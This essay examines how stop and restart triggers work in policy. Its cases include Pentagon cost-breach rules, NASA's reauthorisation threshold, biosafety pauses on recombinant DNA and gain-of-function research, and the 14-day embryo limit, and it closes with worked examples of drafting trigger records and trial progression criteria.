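The Pentagon recorded 37 Nunn-McCurdy breaches between 2007 and 2015, of which 24 were critical. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, cites the Congressional Research Service for 37 programmes with breaches and says that only four were terminated through the act. However, the Service's list contains 31 programmes, six of which breached twice. It describes four cancellations, but one, of a naval missile-defence programme, happened in 2001, before this period.

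That leaves three cancellations among 31 programmes, or about one in ten, which is close to the rate POGO's figures imply. A significant breach can't end a programme, so it is fairer to compare the cancellations with the 24 critical breaches, which gives a rate of at least one in eight.

Reversing the default in 2009 seems to have made little difference. Two of the four cancellations came earlier, when the law did not presume termination. The Service counts the other two, a presidential helicopter and a set of military radios, as coming after the change. However, the defence secretary had announced his plan to cancel the helicopter in April 2009, a month before the presumption became law. Four cases are too few to be sure, and officials rarely cancel a programme for a single reason.

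Certification can also delay a programme's termination. The Air Force declared a critical breach in 2016 on OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, and the Pentagon certified the programme that October. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), from the federal audit office GAO, reports that the Space Force terminated OCX in April 2026, after more than 13 years and $7 billion. The Space Force had little confidence that the system would deliver enough in time to be useful.

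Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Air Force's 50-year-old Minuteman III, is a harder case because the country has no alternative ready. The Air Force reported a critical breach in January 2024. The defence secretary certified the programme despite cost growth that POGO puts at 81%.

Estimates of the overrun differ widely. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) puts the cost at $141 billion or more, citing a February GAO snapshot. GAO's June report repeats an earlier figure of more than $129 billion, which is nearly $35 billion, or about 37%, above the initial estimate. The two calculations evidently use different starting estimates or price bases, but growth would be well above 25% on either one.

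When the Pentagon withdrew Sentinel's milestone approval, it also withdrew the baselines, so the programme now has no approved estimate to breach. Work has continued, and Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* reports that the Air Force and its contractor have assembled a full missile on a Californian test pad and that the first flight is planned for June 2027. In September 2026 the general in charge expected a new Milestone B decision on schedule, by the end of the year. He was comfortable with the cost figures so far but said, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now," according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026), even though one of the four certifications was supposed to establish that the new estimates were reasonable.

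The breach did force changes. Senior officers reconsidered the requirements, beginning with the size of the launch control complexes. The Air Force has also decided to build all new silos, which means another environmental review, according to Defense Daily's *Town Halls for USAF LGM-35A Sentinel to Restart This Month*. Meanwhile, Minuteman III may have to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. A threat to terminate Sentinel is hard to believe while the only alternative is a missile already past its intended service life.

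The defence act for fiscal 2026 kept the basic rule. The U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold*, in a copy checked in September 2026, still sets out what the secretary must do after choosing not to terminate a programme. The act raised some dollar cutoffs, but summaries disagree about which. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, describes higher cutoffs for "major defense acquisition programs", the category that Nunn-McCurdy covers. HKA, a consultancy, says the change applies to the definition of a "major system" and gives new figures of $275 million for research and $1.3 billion for procurement. HKA is probably right, because the old figures it lists don't match the Nunn-McCurdy cutoffs. The difference matters because Congress could exempt a programme from the cost limits just by raising the size at which they begin to apply. The Congressional Research Service confirmed the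 cost-growth percentages in June 2025, six months before the act.

### A cheaper bomb and a late warning

The Pentagon cut its planned order of Small Diameter Bombs from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to need fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the act's broader measure of unit cost rose by 17%, a significant breach, because it includes development and construction costs, which had to be spread over about half as many bombs.

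The arithmetic shows how odd this was. If $F$ is the fixed cost, then

$$\frac{F}{12{,}600} + 23{,}000 = 1.17\left(\frac{F}{24{,}000} + 24{,}000\right)$$

which gives a fixed cost of roughly $170 million. The full cost per bomb therefore rose from about $31,000 to $36,000, while the total bill fell from about $740 million to $460 million. Congress received a warning about a programme that had become cheaper by any ordinary standard.

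The consequences were minor because a significant breach requires only a report. For critical breaches, Congress created an exception in its defence act for fiscal 2012. The programme is still in breach, but it can keep its milestone approval if, without the change in quantity, its unit cost would have risen by no more than 5% over the current baseline, or 10% over the original. Officials must also show that they didn't cut the order because of rising costs, delays or technical problems.

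Averages can hide an overrun as well as create one. By 2016 the estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had grown by 22.9% and 24.0%. Neither increase caused a breach, because the act's limits applied to the average cost across the whole class of ships.

The other fault is delay. Up to 255 days can pass between a manager's first reasonable suspicion of a critical breach and the secretary's certification, or 285 if the cost report has to wait for the president's budget. If a programme's cost is rising by 1% of its baseline each month, a 25% overrun will grow to about 33% in 255 days. The procedure's maximum length, counted from the end of the quarter in which the breach occurred, rose from 97 days in 1983 to 195 under the rules the Service described in 2016.

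Pentagon officials defend some of this delay, arguing that early signs of a breach can be wrong and that managers may still be able to cut costs. That is a fair reason to give managers time before a decision to terminate, but a weaker one for keeping Congress waiting, because the Pentagon could warn Congress early and explain that the figures are provisional.

Even a prompt report may come late in the life of a programme. Most cost growth has happened during development, yet 20 of the 37 breaches came during production. By then much of the money has been spent, and finishing may look cheap compared with starting again. When the Senate debated the original proposal in 1981, John Tower, who chaired its armed services committee, compared such reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

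### Making Congress decide: NASA and the Webb telescope

POGO proposes that a weapons programme should need explicit approval from Congress to continue after a critical breach. NASA already works under a similar rule, and GAO's *NASA* (2026) describes its two thresholds. If NASA expects a major project's development cost to exceed its baseline by 15%, or a milestone to slip by six months, it must report to two congressional committees. If the cost overrun passes 30%, Congress must reauthorise the project, or NASA must stop spending on it after 18 months, the period set by statute.

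This rule puts the decision outside the agency that wants the project, and ends the project if Congress does not act. The default is easier to overturn than it sounds, because the statute counts a later appropriation for the specific project as authorisation, so a line in the ordinary budget is enough.

The best-known case is the James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA expected in 2009 to cost about $5 billion over its life and to launch in 2014. By 2011 the estimate had risen to $8.8 billion and the expected launch had moved to 2018. A House committee proposed cancelling the telescope, but Congress kept it and capped its development cost at $8 billion. NASA adopted the 2011 estimate as its new baseline.

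In 2018, after errors in assembly and testing, the estimate rose again, to $9.7 billion. This was nearly double the 2009 figure, but the 30% rule now measured growth from the re-baselined 2011 figure. The rise from that was only about 9%, too small to need fresh authorisation. NASA still had to go back to Congress because development alone would now cost $8.8 billion, which exceeded the cap, a fixed dollar amount that re-baselining couldn't change.

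Congress raised the cap to $8.8 billion in 2019, and the Webb telescope launched in December 2021. It has performed better than its designers planned. An automatic stop in 2011 would have saved several billion dollars but lost the telescope, which is a serious argument for letting somebody overturn the default. However, Webb's success doesn't justify continuing every project that exceeds its cap, since nobody knew in 2011 how well the telescope would work.

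GAO's 2026 audit suggests that NASA's overruns are now concentrated in a few projects. Only three of the 18 projects in development reported cost overruns during the year, totalling $501 million. The Orion crew capsule accounted for over half of that. Orion's development has cost about $3.5 billion, or roughly 51%, more than its baseline of $6.8 billion. The capsule carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026.

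Meanwhile, NASA stopped or paused three other lunar projects in February and March. It had reported a projected overrun of $229 million for an upgraded rocket, no overrun for a launch tower, and no significant overrun for a small space station. All three faced schedule problems, and NASA had changed its plans for reaching the Moon. The project furthest over budget therefore continued, while two that had met no cost trigger were stopped or paused. This could be reasonable, because an expensive project may still be necessary and one on budget may no longer be needed, but a programme that reviews only its costs will miss the latter.

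### Whether triggers work without cancelling anything

Nunn-McCurdy's supporters can reply that cancellations are the wrong measure of the law's success. Representative Dave McCurdy expected senior officials to ask whether a programme was worth continuing because they feared the reaction of Congress, the White House budget office and the public. If that threat works, managers control their costs and few programmes reach the threshold, so a low number of cancellations would be a sign of success.

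Breaches fell from an average of about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2016, though, the service found that few analysts credited the act. Other possible explanations were tighter budgets, better cost estimates, fewer new programmes and unusually stable leadership in the Pentagon's purchasing office.

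Some managers try hard to avoid a breach. The manager of a Marine Corps attack helicopter programme reportedly cut the planned purchase from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach. Buying fewer units usually raises the average cost, so this should work only if the cut removes the most expensive ones. The case is evidence that the threshold influences decisions, but also that managers can meet it without making anything cheaper to build. A limit on unit costs also does little to prevent delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time for a major programme to deliver its first usable capability at over 12 years, longer than the year before.

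The argument from disclosure is stronger. A critical breach obliges the Pentagon to investigate the cause, compare alternatives and restructure the programme. This process can change the work itself, as Sentinel's new requirements show. Disclosure after lesser breaches is less reliable. The Congressional Research Service found that some programmes give detailed technical reasons in their cost reports, while others say only that the breach occurred because costs had grown.

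A better test of deterrence would compare programmes just above the act's dollar cutoff with similar ones just below it, which don't have to make these reports. If costs grew more slowly above the cutoff, the act would probably be part of the reason. The comparison would be less useful if managers had kept their programmes below the cutoff to avoid the act.

GAO recommends changing the default much earlier in a programme. It criticises a budget process that commits years of funding before anyone understands the programme well. The successful companies it has studied reassess each product at least every six months and hold back most of the money until they have validated a basic working design. A weak project then ends because nobody approves the next payment, while stopping is still cheap and nobody depends on the result.

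## Widening and narrowing scope in steps: the life sciences

Releasing a budget in stages requires a project to justify each increase in size. Biologists have applied a similar idea to dangerous work with the *scope ladder*, which sorts work into levels by risk, sets precautions for each level, and gives conditions for moving a type of experiment up or down. Reviewers can tighten the rules for one kind of work that worries them without stopping everything else, and can loosen them later. It has been hard to build a ladder that people use both to tighten rules and to loosen them.

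### Recombinant DNA and the first ladder

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking other scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. Several committee members did this research themselves.

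The letter asked researchers to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or until there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. It also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the pause a likely end. It didn't specify how good the evaluation had to be or who would judge it.

About 150 people, including 16 journalists and four lawyers, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They knew little more about the hazards than Berg's committee had, but they agreed on containment. They recommended that scientists resume most work, with precautions matched to the estimated hazard of each experiment, but not do the most dangerous experiments. The pause ended because scientists had a plan for managing the risk, although nobody had yet shown that the risk was small.

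The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this plan into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment. According to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, NIH's parent department, P1 meant a laboratory with standard equipment and P4 one specially designed for potentially epidemic pathogens. A separate scale limited how well the host bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. NIH banned a few types of experiment, including any deliberate release into the environment. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the public assessment of the guidelines' effects, appeared eleven weeks after the guidelines.

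The levels were educated guesses, as there were no accidents to calibrate them against, and NIH soon lowered them. The first major revision took effect after thirty months, in January 1979, and NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment for some experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The Congressional Research Service (1982) estimated that about 80% of all studies used this strain. NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions under Section III-F-6*, from a later version of the guidelines, includes K-12 among the systems eligible for exemption.

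Most of the evidence for this relaxation concerned K-12. In June 1977 a group of specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and their chairman reported general agreement that adding foreign DNA could not turn the strain into an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists also tested whether bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could infect mice, and found the risk very low. They published the results in March 1979, two months after the first relaxation took effect.

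NIH's advisory committee discussed each proposed change and public comments in open session, and the NIH director then decided. Biologists dominated the early committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, 14 new members, six of them non-biologists, joined on 29 December 1978. That was four days before the relaxed guidelines took effect, so the broader committee had no real say in the first large relaxation, but it was in place for the K-12 decision a year later.

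Critics, including some of the people at Falmouth, objected that the meeting had answered too narrow a question. The participants agreed that K-12 would not cause an epidemic, but they had not established that it could never harm the person handling it or pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria. The mouse experiments covered a single virus. Critics wanted many more genes and hosts tested before NIH lowered its requirements, but NIH never ran tests on that scale.

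Biologists have since used K-12 for decades, even in school classrooms, without a known outbreak, so NIH was probably right about the strain. But studies of a feeble strain in a closed laboratory were little help in judging riskier steps, such as releasing a hardier strain in a field. In 1983 NIH approved the first outdoor release of modified bacteria, which were meant to protect potato plants from frost. A federal court blocked the test the next year because NIH had not adequately assessed the bacteria's possible effects on the environment.

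The guidelines also had no written condition for raising a containment level. NIH could have raised one at any revision, but researchers had strong reasons to apply for lower levels and nobody had a comparable reason to apply for higher ones. NIH could have partly corrected this imbalance by stating, before each risk experiment, which result would raise the level and which would lower it.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk research. The existing rules depend on the technique, so they cover work on a dangerous natural virus only if researchers alter its genetic material. The draft would cover natural agents that cause human disease, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). Each institution would need NIH's approval, which would lapse after four years, and would have to report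 any incident in a laboratory at either of the two highest containment levels. The comment period ended on 19 October, and NIH may still change the draft.

### Pauses on research that makes pathogens more dangerous

*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of the controversy concerns experiments that make a virus or bacterium more dangerous. Scientists justify these experiments as a way to anticipate outbreaks and prepare vaccines. In late 2011 the public learned that two teams had produced bird flu viruses that could spread among mammals. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause so that governments could discuss the risks, but the pause lasted a year.

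Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against this research, complains in *The Fauci factor* that nobody ever weighed its risks against its supposed benefits, and that even the report that followed the controversy dealt mainly with biological risks. Anthony Fauci, one of the officials he criticises, had argued that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and that the experiments would help scientists stay ahead of it.

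The next pause followed a series of accidents in federal laboratories in 2014 involving anthrax, bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the US government stopped funding new work that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It said the pause would last until a broad deliberation produced a new policy. The health department adopted a system for reviewing risky proposals before funding them, and NIH lifted the pause in December 2017.

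The government published a broader policy in May 2024, after a review of the 2017 system. *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (Congressional Research Service) records that the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 and that institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which called for a replacement within 120 days. An accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), says that laboratory accidents likely caused COVID-19 and the 1977 Russian flu, though the origin of COVID-19 remains disputed.

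The order suspended federally funded work in this area at least until the replacement policy was complete. The replacement was due on 2 September 2025. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, 321 days after the deadline. It also extends the suspension until agencies have issued guidance for carrying out the policy and set up its review bodies.

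| Step | What prompted it | What would allow work to go ahead | When officials or researchers wrote that condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause, 2012 | Dispute over bird flu experiments | 60 days for discussion | At the start, but the pause lasted a year |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Laboratory accidents and the earlier dispute | A new federal policy | In the announcement, with no deadline |
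| End of the pause, 2017 | Completion of that policy | Review of each risky proposal | During the pause |
| New policy, 2024 | Review of the 2017 system | Review of a wider range of work (no new pause) | A year before the policy was due to start |
| Executive order, 2025 | A new president's view that oversight was too weak | At least a replacement policy, due in 120 days | In the order |
| Replacement policy, 2026 | The 2025 order | Guidance and working review bodies | After 14 months of suspension |

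None of the pauses had a restart condition agreed on before the trouble began. Officials wrote the conditions under pressure to act and tied them to finishing a policy. It is easy to verify that a policy is finished, but the government can finish one without learning anything about whether the research is safe. It can also miss its own deadline with little consequence for itself while the researchers wait. An agency could have reduced both problems by agreeing years earlier which kinds of accident would stop which work, and which safety checks would restart it.

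The 2026 policy sets three levels of scrutiny. Dangerous gain-of-function research can't receive federal money. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. Research that might turn into it, called potential dangerous gain-of-function research, needs a recommendation from a single outside review body. Other work in American laboratories goes ahead, but researchers must keep checking whether it has moved into a higher category.

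The line between the top two levels is vague. An experiment falls under the ban if it has a "substantial risk" of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, and could seriously harm society. It needs only a review if it "could potentially" have one of those outcomes. The U.S. Government gives no probability for either phrase, though its definition of "the potential" excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. A biologist who thinks the chance is 5% can't tell from the definitions which category applies. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work may lose funding for up to five years.

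According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the broad definitions could stop research the country needs for responding to outbreaks. The review body can partly address this by considering a project within 30 days during a declared health emergency or when the project is critical to national security. That would help during an outbreak, but would help less with the slow research needed beforehand to make a fast response possible.

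Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) confirmed in August 2026 that work NIH had flagged the year before was still on hold. Counting from the date on the policy, agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. By early December there was no sign that they had lifted the suspension. The flagged projects won't resume as soon as it is lifted, because agencies will only then start processing them under the new rules, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and the outside review alone may take 90 days or more.

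### How hard it should be to restart

The 2026 policy makes stopping much easier than restarting. A single researcher who suspects that an experiment has become dangerous must halt it immediately, without first persuading a committee, and notify the funder within 24 hours. Resuming may require a new risk assessment and involve the institution's review committee, the funder and the outside body. This imbalance makes sense if an escape would be far worse than a delay.

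The beetle team also made restarting harder than stopping. Work stops when damage exceeds 5% and restarts only after two surveys in a row with damage below 2%. The gap between the two figures keeps the team from switching back and forth whenever a survey lands just above or below 5%.

However, suppose that native insects damage 4% of lilies in an ordinary year, and that surveys vary around this figure with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Even if the beetles damaged no lilies, the chance of a halt would be about 16% each year. After a halt, each survey would have only a 2.3% chance of finding less than 2% damage. If the surveys were independent, the team would wait nearly 2,000 years on average for two such results in a row, so the rule would unintentionally make the halt permanent in effect.

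The team could have discovered this by surveying the lake for a few seasons before releasing any beetles. It could also compare the lilies with those in a similar lake without beetles, and restart when the difference is small. The restart condition would then depend on harm from the programme, and much less on a dry summer that damaged lilies in both lakes.

An evidence-based restart condition can also fail because nobody gathers the evidence, particularly if the pause has led the people who would gather it to take other jobs. A deadline for reviewing the pause helps. The 2026 policy sets a similar deadline for its rules as a whole, which the White House science office must review at least every four years. That review is the only scheduled chance to reconsider the ban itself, because no research result would automatically remove a type of experiment from it.

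### The 14-day limit on embryo research

British law sets a much simpler limit on human embryo research, proposed in 1984 by a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Scientists may not keep an embryo in the laboratory longer than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner. The streak is a faint line of cells that marks where the body will form. It usually appears at about day 15, and by then an embryo can generally no longer split into twins, so some people regard the streak's appearance as the start of an individual.

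Bristows' *Human embryo research*, a law firm's account of the debate, explains that the Warnock committee chose 14 days because it falls before the primitive streak appears. The streak was the biological reason for the limit, but using it alone would have required inspectors to examine embryos and argue about what they saw, whereas they can check a date in a logbook. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock's explanation that "everyone can count up to 14". Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

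For about 25 years, the 14-day limit on embryo research hardly restricted scientists. According to BioEdge's *UK scientists to push for 28-day limit on cultivation of embryos*, few people questioned it, mostly because embryos rarely survived in a dish for more than a few days. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* notes that scientists now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it. In IBTimes UK's *UK Scientists Advocate for Comprehensive Review of 14-Day Rule on Embryo Research*, one researcher said that experiments beyond day 14 were probably now possible.

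Proposals to move the 14-day limit followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence funders and journals around the world, took growing embryos past 14 days off its list of prohibited work and called for public discussion. Its guidelines would let a country consider such work if the public broadly supported it, the law allowed it, and specialists reviewed each project. These conditions replaced a fixed time limit, though the society didn't define how much public support counts as broad.

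The society's 2025 update dealt mainly with embryo models. Scientists grow these from stem cells without fertilising an egg, so a limit that counts days from fertilisation doesn't obviously apply to them. The update requires each project to have a scientific reason and a defined endpoint, and forbids growing a model to the point where it might be able to live. Each team therefore has to set its own stopping point before it starts, subject to oversight.

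BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, Britain's fertility regulator, recommended in 2024 that the legal limit be extended from 14 days to 28. Supporters say that research between weeks two and four could explain some miscarriages and birth defects. After about day 28, scientists can study tissue that women donate after ending a pregnancy, so they have less need for embryos grown in a dish. The 28-day figure therefore depends mostly on when the research becomes less useful, while the 14-day figure rests on a belief that an embryo's status changes when the primitive streak appears. Someone who holds that belief has no reason to accept the usefulness of later research as an answer to their objection.

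Opponents include people who reject all embryo research and people who accept the current limit but want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before anyone extends it. The HFEA considered both views and decided that the case for extension was stronger. It could have made the next step depend on evidence, as the second group wanted, by listing the questions that research within the limit must answer before Parliament considers going further. Advocates of extension would probably reply that the unanswered questions about weeks three and four can't be settled at day 13.

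The law hasn't changed. In *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics promised the final report of a large review for mid-2026. In July, minutes published by HFEA (2026) gave the expected date as autumn, and the council doesn't seem to have published the report by early December. According to the council's *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, the review covers the science, the ethics and public attitudes before comparing options for the law.

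The Netherlands has loosened a different part of its rules. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the Dutch senate voted by 38 to 35 in November 2026 to let scientists create embryos for research. They could previously use only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which were too old to show what happens just after fertilisation. The new law opens that earlier stage to research but keeps the 14-day limit and forbids placing these embryos in a womb.

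Critics of an extension can fairly ask what purpose a limit serves if people propose moving it as soon as it stops somebody. Better equipment doesn't change when the primitive streak forms. But the Warnock committee couldn't weigh the benefits of work that nobody yet knew how to do, and those benefits are a legitimate reason to review the limit. A trigger in the 1990 law, such as a formal review once embryos could survive for ten days, would have made it easier to tell a fair review from a convenient one. The debate would then have begun in 2016 on terms set before the new results were known. As it was, the regulator took eight years to make a recommendation, and the old limit remained the default in the meantime.

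### Ruling out mirror bacteria in advance

In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody create a mirror bacterium unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that it could spread widely. No one can make one yet, and they thought it was at least a decade away.

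This proposal set a default and a restart condition before anyone had made a mirror bacterium. Some of the scientists who wrote it had been interested in making one. The group also wanted to leave room for work on individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs. By July 2026, the US government had added a footnote to its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research that included the creation of mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes this as in line with what many of the signatories wanted. The footnote applies only to federally funded work and omits the scientists' exception for compelling new evidence.

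A ban is least disruptive at this stage, because few laboratories, salaries or reputations depend on the work. The 14-day limit on embryo research was equally undisruptive in 1990, but it was not really tested until scientists could culture embryos for that long. A limit on mirror bacteria is also harder to define than a number of days. Much of the research that would make them possible has other uses, and if a ban covers only the finished organism, scientists could legally complete every step except the last, leaving regulators very little time to act. Regulators could set a review point at an earlier step, such as the first working mirror system for making proteins, but the review would also cover some researchers who have no interest in building an organism.

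The restart condition is hard to meet because researchers are not allowed to build a mirror bacterium to test whether it is safe. Any reassuring evidence would have to come from studies of its separate molecules or from theory. Critics of the recombinant DNA guidelines objected to a similar inference, which generalised from one weak strain to all bacteria. The scientists who proposed the limit could make the condition more useful by stating now which indirect results they would accept, or by admitting that they can't think of any.

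## Recording the commitment, choosing who decides and controlling changes

Rules often fail because they leave something out. The six checkpoints for cloud brightening had no thresholds, and the letter that paused recombinant DNA research didn't name anyone to judge when the pause could end. A team can find most such gaps before work begins by filling in a standard record for each trigger and then looking for ways the trigger could fail.

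### A trigger record

A complete record has ten fields, which are filled in for the ten-year beetle programme in the table. The indicator is now the difference in damage between the lake and a similar one without beetles, instead of the damage in the lake alone.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the beetle programme |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What does the programme watch? | Share of lilies with insect damage in the treated lake, minus the share in the comparison lake |
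| Instrument | Who measures it, and how? | Hired divers inspect 1,000 lilies in each lake every September, 20 at each of 50 random sites. A lily is damaged if insects have eaten a tenth of any leaf |
| Threshold | What value matters? | 3 percentage points |
| Treatment of uncertainty | What if the result is unclear? | If the 90% range includes 3, releases wait while divers inspect 3,000 more lilies in each lake. If the range for all 4,000 still reaches 3, the trigger is met |
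| Review interval | How often does anyone look? | Every September, plus panel meetings at the end of years three and six |
| Decision-maker | Who decides? | Five people from outside the university and the river authority, with two named substitutes. Three votes carry a decision |
| Deadline | By when? | Final survey result by 31 October, panel decision within 60 days of a met trigger |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides? | Releases stop the day the trigger is met and resume only if the panel votes for it. A missing result counts as a met trigger |
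| Restart condition | What ends a halt that the panel upholds? | Two surveys in a row of 4,000 lilies in each lake, with both ranges wholly below 3 |
| Amendment rule | Who can change this record, and when? | A separate group that has not seen the results. Changes apply only to later surveys, and old versions stay public |

This record covers only the halting of releases. The first open-water release needs its own record, because a halt can't remove beetles that are already breeding.

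### Testing the record before signing it

Suppose storms keep the divers out of the water and there is no result by the end of October. Under the beetle record, releases stop until the panel votes to resume them, which it would probably do once the divers had finished and found little damage. If the weather really was to blame, the stop is a false alarm, but it disrupts little work if the team releases few beetles in winter. Many rules would let releases continue because nobody had measured anything above the threshold, which would reward a team for postponing a survey it expected to go badly.

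The next year, the divers find damage on 6% of lilies in the treated lake and 4% in the comparison lake. The difference is 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. (It would be about 1 if every lily were independent, but lilies at the same site tend to resemble each other.) The 90% range therefore runs from 0 to 4, with the threshold inside it. If the record gave only a threshold, people could argue for whichever reading of this result they preferred, and the choice makes an enormous difference:

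| Releases stop if | Chance of a halt if the beetles do no harm | Chance if they damage an extra 4% of lilies |
|---|---|---|
| The whole range is above 3 | Almost none | 20% |
| The best estimate is above 3 | 0.6% | 80% |
| Any of the range is above 3 | 20% | 99% |
| The range still reaches 3 after a second survey | Under 0.1% | 99% |

The second survey does so well because quadrupling the number of lilies halves the error. If the combined difference is 2.4 points, the range is 1.4 to 3.4, and releases stop.

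This rule is stricter than it looks, because a true difference of 2 points, which the team considers acceptable, would halt releases almost half the time. The table includes only sampling error. If the natural difference between the lakes varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 point, the false alarm rate rises to about 4% a year, or about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in ten surveys. This is another reason to survey both lakes for a few seasons first.

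In year five the university wants to replace the divers with underwater cameras, which miss three in ten damaged lilies. Where divers would find 7% and 4% of lilies damaged, the cameras would find 4.9% and 2.8%. The difference drops from 3 percentage points to 2.1 although nothing in the lake has changed, much as re-baselining shrinks a cost overrun. The amendment rule prevents a switch halfway through a survey, but the new method could still loosen the threshold from the following year. The team should add that both methods will run side by side for two seasons, that the divers' figures will count during that time, and that the threshold for cameras will be 2.1 points afterwards.

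If beetles reach the comparison lake, damage rises in both lakes and the difference between them shrinks, so the harm looks smaller as it spreads. The record therefore also needs to name a reserve lake and state that finding beetles in the comparison lake is itself a reassessment trigger.

Finally, two panel members resign and the 60 days pass without a vote. Releases stay halted, and the substitutes step in. But the record doesn't cover a missed meeting in year three, when there may be no halt in place. If the panel failed to meet then, the programme would carry on without its review. Adding a line that bars releases the following spring until the panel has met would fix this.

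### A gap in a trial's traffic lights

Experienced researchers leave gaps like these too. *Talking in primary care (TIP)* (Bishop, Cross and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of online training that teaches doctors, nurses and physiotherapists in English and Welsh general practices to communicate with more empathy and realistic optimism. Its supplement, *Stop-Go Progression Criteria* (Bishop, 2024), gives the conditions for continuing the trial, which apply six months after patient recruitment starts.

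| Light | Practices | Patients | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 21 | and 420 | Continues as planned |
| Amber | 15 to 20 | and at least 150 | Discusses remedies with the steering committee and funder |
| Red | Fewer than 15 | and fewer than 150 | Discusses every way to save the trial, and stops if none is feasible |

A trial with 16 practices and 120 patients fits none of the three categories, because it has too few patients for amber and too many practices for red. Trials with 14 practices and 200 patients, or 21 practices and 300 patients, also fit none of them.

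That last case could easily arise. The team first planned to recruit 42 practices, averaging 20 patients each in the trial's main group, people with muscle or joint pain. It later changed this to 53 practices averaging 14. At that average, 21 practices would supply 294 patients, which is too few patients for green but too many practices for amber. It is also unclear whether the 420 patients include the trial's second group, people who came about something else. Green and amber both require "a good pipeline" of further recruits, but nobody defined that term.

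The gap probably mattered little in this trial, because amber and red both begin with a discussion between the same people. It would matter far more if red meant an automatic halt. A safer rule would be red for fewer than 15 practices or fewer than 150 patients, green for at least 21 practices and at least 420 patients, and amber otherwise. Every combination would then have exactly one colour. A trial with 14 practices and 500 patients would be red, and if the team finds that absurd, it is better to discover the problem while drafting the rule.

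### How trial teams use such criteria

Researchers had little guidance on writing these criteria when Avery, Williamson and colleagues (2017) studied them in *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*. They reviewed 309 publications, found only 11 trials with an internal pilot (a first stage whose data count towards the final result), and held a workshop with trial researchers, statisticians and funders. Most criteria concerned recruitment, patients' adherence to their assigned treatment, and completeness of the data. Published reports often omitted the criteria or gave few details of them.

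Avery and colleagues suggest that a traffic-light system may work better than a simple choice between stop and go. They recommend setting recruitment targets as a rate per centre per month, because centres often open late. A target set as a total by a fixed date, which Bishop's criteria use, doesn't show whether a shortfall comes from late paperwork or unwilling patients. They also warn against running a pilot only in the keenest centres, since other centres may recruit more slowly.

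Examples from Avery and colleagues suggest that a missed criterion often leads to negotiation. A trial of a portable scale meant to help obese children eat more slowly missed all its criteria and stopped. A Sheffield trial of ways to keep middle-aged people exercising missed its target of collecting three-month data from at least 75% of participants. It went ahead with changes to its design, then closed early because of poor recruitment and missing data. Avery and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would stop a trial under a preset rule without first looking for a remedy, and funders may invite a "rescue plan" with revised criteria.

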